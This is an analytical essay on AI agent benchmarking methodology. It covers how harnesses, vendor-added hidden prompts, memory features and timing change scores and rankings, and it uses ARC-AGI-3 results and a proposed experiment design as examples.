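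A harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand for the benchmark, scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it.

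This objection is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no knowledge of particular games. But if products differ even in general features, their ranking can't be attributed to the models alone. If GPT with compaction beats Claude without it, compaction may be the reason. If each model uses its own vendor's compaction, the result may depend on whose version is better. A researcher comparing training methods needs to separate the effect of the model from the effect of these features, though a buyer doesn't.

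OpenAI also questioned whether the official comparison had been equal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, called this a "potential parity issue" and was willing to accept such settings if evaluators reported them along with the cost. A shared harness can follow the same steps for two vendors and still give one model more memory if the vendors' interfaces keep different information by default.

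### Can the order survive when the scores change?

This would matter less if changes in setup shifted every model's score by about the same amount. Image classification provides good evidence of something like this. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

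The computer scientist Moritz Hardt develops this into a broader defence of benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that rankings are more reliable than the scores behind them. He and Olawale Salaudeen tested the idea with ImageNot (2024), a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. When they trained well-known kinds of image classifier on it, the classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

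Language models fit the pattern less easily. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt, Guanhua Zhang and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, their rankings differed from one benchmark to another. The rankings agreed much better after the researchers gave every model the same additional training on each benchmark's material. One likely reason is that the models' earlier training had prepared them unequally for the benchmarks.

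That study supports stable rankings only when models are equally prepared, and it covers conventional language benchmarks, not agents that interpret images and use tools over many steps. A shared harness doesn't equalize preparation. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on some of its own tool formats, and another vendor's model may never have been trained on the format the harness uses. Preparing every agent equally would require access to each closed model's weights, or at least a training service for it.

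Prompts may also matter less when a model only has to answer a question. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond across various prompts and temperatures, a range that chance could explain. Agent runs have more opportunities to diverge, because one misread tool result can change every later step.

In published agent scores, changing the harness preserves some gaps between models and alters others. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a set of 50 coding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in a harness made for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so it must have scored at least slightly higher than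 GPT-5 in the coding harness. In the general-purpose harness it scored lower than GPT-5, unless its coding-harness score was about 60% or higher.

The earlier comparisons of three models in four harnesses were just as uneven, with no ranking reversals on one benchmark and many on another. Hardt's argument is therefore a reason for evaluators to check whether an agent ranking is stable, but not to assume that it is. The order is most likely to stay the same across harnesses when the models are far apart in performance and the harnesses leave most decisions to them.

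### Two orders on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize responded to the dispute by reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the vendor's service preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the context management its vendor designed for it.

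For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the difference was enormous:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The choice of reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 points with the adapter. The model could evidently solve nearly all the games at any effort setting, but it often failed to do so without its earlier reasoning. On the games it solved in both harnesses, the adapter also cut its total token use by 49%.

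The rankings conflict on the November models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% in the same harness. ARC Prize's *Results* reverses the order, listing GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter. *Results* doesn't give the harness for Fable's score, but 97.72% is so far above 79% that Fable very probably had an adapter too.

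| Setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 70.3% | 79% | Which model does better when its own notes are its only memory? |
| Vendor's context management for both | 100% | 97.7% (adapter inferred) | Which model does better with its vendor's memory features? |
| Adapter for GPT, Standard for Claude | 100% | 79% | None |

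Fable leads by 8.7 points in the first row and trails by 2.3 in the second. The order changes because the adapter appears to add about 30 points to GPT-6.2's score and 19 to Fable's. In the Standard harness, a model has to decide after each move what it will need later, and it loses whatever it leaves out. Fable may be better at this than GPT-6.2. It may also have depended less on hidden reasoning, or its vendor's interface may have handled the Standard harness's requests better. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

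The first row is stronger evidence of a difference than the second. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average of several, and the 2.3-point gap in the second row is small and lies between two nearly perfect scores. The benchmark has also become too easy to distinguish between the best models once they have their adapters. It is safer to conclude that Fable did better in the Standard harness and that the two were about equal with vendor features.

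The third row is the comparison readers are most likely to make by accident. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only GPT-6 had the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised this comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rises sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize now promises in its policy to label the harness for each result, but its list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column.

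Spending limits can also differ between models under a shared harness. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, yet each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. If an evaluator enforces a limit for only one of two models, that model may have to stop earlier for reasons unrelated to its ability.

ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence about VLMs because its interface returns each game frame as text, so neither vendor's image processing could affect the result. It shows that memory features alone can change which of two models ranks higher. A screenshot benchmark would add differences in image resizing to the differences in memory features.

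### What a shared harness cannot equalize

The Standard harness sends the same instructions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company's service can add its own text, filter the request or process its contents before the request reaches the model. Every shared harness has this limit because it standardizes only what the evaluator sends.

The gap between two models still includes the difference in *h*, the effect of each model's hosted runtime. A short hidden instruction probably couldn't account for all of Fable's 8.7-point lead, judging by the 3% drop that Anthropic measured from one line in Claude Code. But hidden text is only one part of a runtime. Whether OpenAI's service kept earlier reasoning made a difference of at least 36 points for GPT-6 Astra, so one can't assume that *h* is generally small.

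An evaluator can use fewer vendor features by sending plain text and parsing the model's tool calls from its replies. This avoids the system prompt that Anthropic's service adds to requests with tools. But it puts models at a disadvantage if their vendors trained them to use structured tool calls, because the harness then fits them poorly.

The Provider Adapter has the opposite problem, because it gives more of the harness's work to the vendor. ARC Prize says it can't see the reasoning state OpenAI preserves. With the Standard harness, it could read what GPT-6 Astra carried forward, such as the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. If a run with the adapter goes wrong, an evaluator can't check whether the model planned badly or the service's summary omitted something important.

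### Open-weight models as controls

An evaluator can run an open-weight model without the vendor's runtime. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model in Codex, OpenAI's harness, without internet access. A recorder on the server saved the exact sequence of tokens in each run, so someone studying a failure could read everything the model received, including all the text that Codex added. With GPT in Codex, an outsider can read the harness's code but not the full input that OpenAI's service gives the model.

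Evaluators have this control over an open-weight model only if they serve it themselves and check the chat template, image processing and settings. When ARC Prize tests an open model, it uses the developer's own service or another public provider. Those hosts can introduce errors, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, the choice of host is the largest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

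Testing self-hosted models can show whether a harness changes how they rank when no vendor interferes. The medical study ran five self-hosted open models in five harnesses and still found that a harness's effect depended on the model, which hidden prompts can't explain. This makes it more plausible that the same is true of closed models, though not necessarily to the same degree.

Tests on open models can also show how much the kind of text vendors add affects scores. An evaluator could place the instructions that users extracted from GPT-5 before an open model's prompt, then run a benchmark with and without them. The evaluator could also shrink every 4K screenshot to the size an older Claude receives and measure how many points an open VLM loses when small icons blur. If twenty open models each lost less than one point, such changes would be a less likely explanation for a ten-point gap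 between Claude and GPT.

A shared harness may be able to make a ranking fair, but a closed model may react differently from an open one to the same system prompt. Vendors can train a model with the instructions that their service later adds, so the model may follow them more closely than an open model would, or do worse without them. An open model given Anthropic's published prompt text also lacks the parts that Anthropic doesn't publish.

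Nor can an open model serve as a fixed point from which to measure two closed ones. Suppose A scores 80, B scores 76 and a self-hosted model O scores 70. A leads O by 10 and B leads O by 6, and subtracting one lead from the other gives

(80 − 70) − (76 − 70) = 80 − 76 = 4.

O's score cancels out. The remaining four points still include whatever the two vendors' runtimes contributed, however carefully the evaluator ran O.

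Evaluators also have to check which open model they are running. To fit Qwen on limited hardware, Frieder removed some of the model's parts, stored others at three bits per weight and trained it to recover lost quality. One selected submission for each benchmark also used weights that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. His best ARC-AGI-3 submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, but Frieder's agent used a different harness, played different games and could save what it had learned in files. The score therefore reflects his whole system and doesn't show that Qwen is better than GPT.

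## Which experiment supports which claim, and what should be reported?

A score can support a claim about a whole system, as Frieder's does, without supporting a claim about the model inside it. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what a result should mean before they spend money on runs. The table applies that advice to four common claims about agents.

| Claim | Minimum experiment | What can still mislead |
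|---|---|---|
| This tool helps this model | One model in one harness, on the same tasks with and without the tool, with its other tools unchanged | Vendor text that changes with the tool; extra reasoning or attempts that come with it; an update partway through |
| This product does better on these tasks | Each product as customers get it, on the same tasks, with the same limits on time and money | Later updates; tasks unlike the buyer's own; testing through the API what people will use in an app |
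| This model does better in this harness | Both models in one fixed harness, on the same tasks, during the same hours | Hidden prompts, image processing and filters; a harness that suits one model's training |
| This model is better across harnesses | Every model in every harness, with at least two harnesses | Hidden prompts, image processing and filters, which follow a model into every harness; too few harnesses, or harnesses that are too similar |

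A claim about a product needs a test of the product itself. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the vendors' APIs and apps. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The rankings sometimes changed too. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the app. Vendors don't reveal exactly which version of a model an app uses, so part of the difference may come from the model, which matters to a researcher but not to someone choosing an app.

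### A plan with 4,800 runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra on 200 image tasks, and to find out whether a zoom tool helps either of them. Each model runs in two open-source harnesses, such as OpenCode and DeepAgents, with the zoom tool and without it. With three runs of each task in each condition, the total is

2 × 2 × 2 × 200 × 3 = 4,800 runs.

Zhang and colleagues require at least two models in two harnesses to separate model effects from harness effects, with the same tasks, environment, grader and stopping rules throughout. The plan here adds the tool as a third factor.

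When the evaluator removes the zoom tool, the agent keeps its other tools, so Anthropic's service adds its tool-use prompt with or without the zoom tool. The evaluator also prepares one copy of each picture small enough for both services to accept without shrinking. The zoom tool crops from the original.

Three runs are necessary because the evaluator often can't switch off a model's randomness. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for example, reject any change to the default sampling settings (Mehta, 2026, *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*).

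The evaluator runs the tasks in random order and starts all eight conditions of each task within a few minutes of each other. If each block of eight takes five minutes, one round of 200 tasks takes about 17 hours. The three rounds should fall on different days of the week.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, show why the timing matters. From August to October 2025, they gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours. Its average score rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns, which together spanned about 14% of the scale. They used only one problem, so the swings may differ in size on other tasks. *GardenBench* (2026), which repeats the same tasks every day, found that DeepSeek's V4 models fluctuated much more than Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 over two weeks in August 2026.

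Running the conditions together makes a comparison of Claude with itself more reliable, because a temporary problem with the service lowers both scores. It helps less when comparing Claude with GPT, since the two services may have problems at different times. Spreading the rounds over several days averages out some of this variation.

Every hour or two, the evaluator also sends each service the same 20 or so probe requests and records the answers and the tokens billed. One probe could ask for today's date, and another could ask the model to read barely legible digits in a fixed picture. If the model can no longer read them, the vendor may have changed its image processing. A text question, sent with and without a tool, would show whether the number of text tokens billed had grown.

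*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a probe that uses fewer tokens and tests it on 131 endpoints, the addresses where services accept requests. The probe uses inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next tokens, so a small change in the model can change its answer. The method is most sensitive at low temperature, which evaluators can't set for the newer Claude models, so those would probably need more repetitions. If the probes show a change partway through, the evaluator should analyse the periods before and after it separately. Stable probe results are some evidence that nothing changed, but they don't prove it.

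**Access errors.** Starting many runs at once can exceed an account's request limit. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had AI agents run the companies in a simulated supply chain, with three models working in parallel. GPT-6 Luna exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and 8 of its 288 calls failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 22 calls because its replies hit a length limit. The software treated every failed call as a decision to order nothing and recorded it as a broken rule. Amar now publishes failed calls for each model separately from the agents' decisions.

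Such errors can be very common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and excluded about 27% of the original trials as infrastructure failures. It kept trials in which the agent ran out of time, because a grader can still check the work the agent had done. Of those trials, 11.8% passed.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly reported that its vision service was down and got a failing grade. The researchers now treat any episode with that kind of connection error as inconclusive, whether the agent passed or failed, because rerunning only the failures would give the model extra chances to succeed.

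In the 4,800-run plan, the evaluator should rerun the whole block of eight after an access error, so that the conditions are still tested close together in time. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases. For example, after Amar raised the length limit, DeepSeek seven times used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. Amar counts these as failed calls, but a customer would probably count them as wrong answers.

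**Analysis.** Eight conditions allow 28 comparisons between pairs. If there were no real differences, one or two of them would still look significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should therefore publish the main comparisons, the exclusion rules and the harness versions before the first run. Here are some invented scores for two models, in per cent:

| | Harness 1, no zoom | Harness 1, zoom | Harness 2, no zoom | Harness 2, zoom |
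|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 66 | 56 | 63 |
| Model B | 52 | 60 | 58 | 66 |

The evaluator averages the three runs of each task under each condition, then subtracts one condition's average from the other's for each task. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of each comparison is 0.4/√200, or 2.8 percentage points. The error is still this large because the 4,800 runs cover only 200 different tasks.

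The zoom tool adds 7 to 11 points, at least two and a half standard errors, so the evaluator can say it helps both models in both harnesses. Model A's six-point lead in harness 1 is just over two standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence that A does better there. Its three-point deficit in harness 2 and its average lead of 1.5 points could easily be chance, so the results don't support the claim that A is better across harnesses.

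The gap between the models changes by nine points from one harness to the other, which suggests an interaction between model and harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend listing every ranking reversal and reporting the size of the interaction with an interval, because the usual measure of that size is too high in small experiments. The evaluator would need about 710 tasks for a three-point gap to reach two standard errors.

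### How strong would a hidden prompt have to be?

Under this plan, the evaluator can't remove the effects of the vendors' hidden instructions from the gap between A and B, but can calculate how large those effects would have to be to change the conclusion. If A leads by *G* points, the true gap is zero when A's hidden instructions help A by *G* points more than B's help B. The evaluator can then check whether any known prompt has had an effect that large.

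Researchers have measured the date more thoroughly than any other hidden text. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleatgues (2026) ran nine open-weight models with each date of 2024 in the system prompt and changed nothing else. They also tested GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025, with the date that OpenAI's service supplied. No date was good for every model or every test. Their headline figures compare the best date with the worst, so two typical dates would usually differ by much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge test MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of the average accuracy.

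Mehta recovered the prompt that Google's coding agent Antigravity adds without showing it to the user, then gave it to Claude models in Claude Code. The prompt asks for polished visual design, among other things. The web apps the models built with it looked much better but worked about as well as before.

In two other experiments, researchers swapped whole prompts. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse what they remember about a user, compared system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Augur* (2026) gave a fine-tuned Qwen model either the prompt its app normally uses or a generic one. With the generic prompt, the model gave verdicts outside the five the grader accepted.

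| What changed | Measured effect | Could it erase 3 points? | Could it erase 17 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line limiting length in Claude Code | 3% on one evaluation, nothing on earlier ones | Just about | No |
| The date, GPT-5.1, one week | Up to 4 points | Yes | No |
| The date, nine open models, best date against worst | Up to 6 points on multiple choice, 7 on code, 14 on mathematics | Yes | No |
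| Antigravity's prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.5 out of 42 on function | No | No |
| Antigravity's prompt, all Claude models tested | 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5 on appearance | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini style of prompt | No systematic effect on 50 samples | No | No |
| App's own prompt or a generic one, fine-tuned Qwen | 73% or 0%, on 11 cases | Yes | Yes |

A three-point gap between vendors fails this check because several ordinary prompt changes, including a date unrelated to the questions, have had effects of about that size. Even if an evaluator used enough tasks to rule out chance, hidden prompt text could still plausibly explain the gap.

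The 17-point gap between Haiku and the small Qwen in Lu and colleagues' chart study is stronger evidence of a real difference. If the two models were equally accurate, something in Haiku's setup must have raised its error rate from 5.2% to 22.2%. The closest measured case to yes-or-no chart questions is multiple choice, where the date changed scores by at most six points. Even if hidden text lowered Haiku's score by six points and the two ways of averaging accounted for another 1.6, more than nine points would remain. An ordinary hidden prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although differences in reasoning budget or session history could still explain much of it.

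However, system prompts could have larger effects than those measured. The experiments cover only the prompts that researchers happened to test, and none is known to have involved reading charts or photographs. The *Augur* result has only 11 cases, but it shows that the wrong prompt can make a working model fail completely. The effect also depends on the model, so the same prompt could widen the gap between one pair of models and close it between another. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of following instructions over many turns, removing the system prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro's results the most but improved Llama 4's.

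Prompts are also only one part of what a vendor adds. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by putting copies of their system prompts into API requests. The average absolute gap between API and app fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though some of the copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The largest single gap was 28.4 points, for Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model flatters its user. Two ways of reaching what is supposed to be the same model can therefore differ by more than 17 points.

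### The Harness Card, with additions for vision

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a Harness Card, a short seven-part form describing the software around the model. They filled one in for the Full harness from their coding experiment. The table summarizes the card and their example, and its last column adds what a reader would need to know about a vision agent that runs on a vendor's service.

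| Layer | What the card covers | Example: the Full harness | Addition for a hosted vision agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds | Where each tool's code runs, and the vendor's limits there |
| Tool | Tools, descriptions, error messages | Only relevant tools, with short descriptions | Format of requests and tool calls |
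| Context | Length limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of older steps | Full text of the evaluator's prompts; image size before and after processing; tokens billed beyond those sent |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, rollback | Three attempts after an error | Access errors and reruns for each model |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs; last ten states kept | Endpoint, model version, date and time of each run |
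| Verification | Parser, self-checks, tests of the output | Self-checks and full validation | Coordinate format; share of answers the parser rejected |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | A list of allowed tools | Refusals, and answers from a substitute model |

The card has no field for text that a vendor's service adds or requests that it filters. Either could have happened with all three models in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment. They called GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 through the vendors' services with default settings, to keep the behaviour that each vendor intended. The card's minimum fields also omit the wording of the evaluator's own system prompt.

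For the line chart with the two crossing products, the extra entries might record that the evaluator sent the image at 3840 × 2160, that Claude Opus 5.5 received it at 2576 × 1449 according to Anthropic's rule, that the zoom tool ran in the evaluator's container, and that Anthropic billed 286 tokens for its tool-use prompt. A reader could then see that Claude's first view of the chart was smaller than GPT-6 Astra's. The evaluator should mark which entries are measurements and which come from the vendor's documentation. Wang and colleagues do something similar in a table that separates the layers they controlled, those they tested and those they couldn't observe.

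Some fields, such as the wording of a vendor's hidden text, will have to stay blank.

### What only vendors can supply

Vendors could fill most of these gaps by publishing the text they add to API requests, giving each version an identifier, and letting users turn the added text off.

The identifier is necessary because a fixed model version doesn't guarantee a fixed prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that vendors offer version-pinned endpoints, which suggests that the model will stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used one for GPT-5.1, but its accuracy on GPQA's science questions still varied by up to four points within a week. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so the likely cause is the date in the prompt, which changes daily, though OpenAI could have changed something else overnight.

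A public archive of prompts wouldn't be enough either. Anthropic now plans to introduce some Claude Code changes gradually, so two customers could receive different prompts on the same day. The chatbot Grok also ran with improperly modified system prompts on three occasions in 2025, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. If each reply carried an identifier computed from the text the model received, evaluators could detect both kinds of change without reading the prompt.

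With a switch to turn off the vendor's text, evaluators could run a benchmark with and without it and measure the difference, instead of relying on a sensitivity check. The score without the text wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because vendors may train a model to expect it. The fine-tuned Qwen model in *Augur* did best with the prompt it normally runs under. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found that models tended to follow instructions best with their makers' default prompts. Evaluators should therefore publish both scores. A setting that lets evaluators set the date would be more useful than one that removes it, because a simulation could then supply its own.

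OpenAI employees said that the injected text was meant to prevent mistakes, and that there was no date setting because the API needed to be simple and they had other priorities. These are reasons to keep the text on by default and to delay adding an off switch, but not to keep the wording secret.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, weakens another possible reason for withholding them, which is that publishing them would help people get around a vendor's safeguards. Leaked prompts consisted mostly of practical instructions for doing the task, with much less about values or refusals, and a comparison with prompts that vendors had published supported this. Text added to API requests may be different, but a vendor could withhold the sensitive lines and publish the rest.

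Some system prompts are already public, including Anthropic's app prompts, part of its tool-use prompt, and the open-source prompts of Codex and Gemini CLI. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the complete text it adds to API requests, and neither documents a version identifier for that text or a general setting to remove it. Makers of open-weight models disclose the most, because any default prompt comes with the model. The makers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 recommend using no system prompt.
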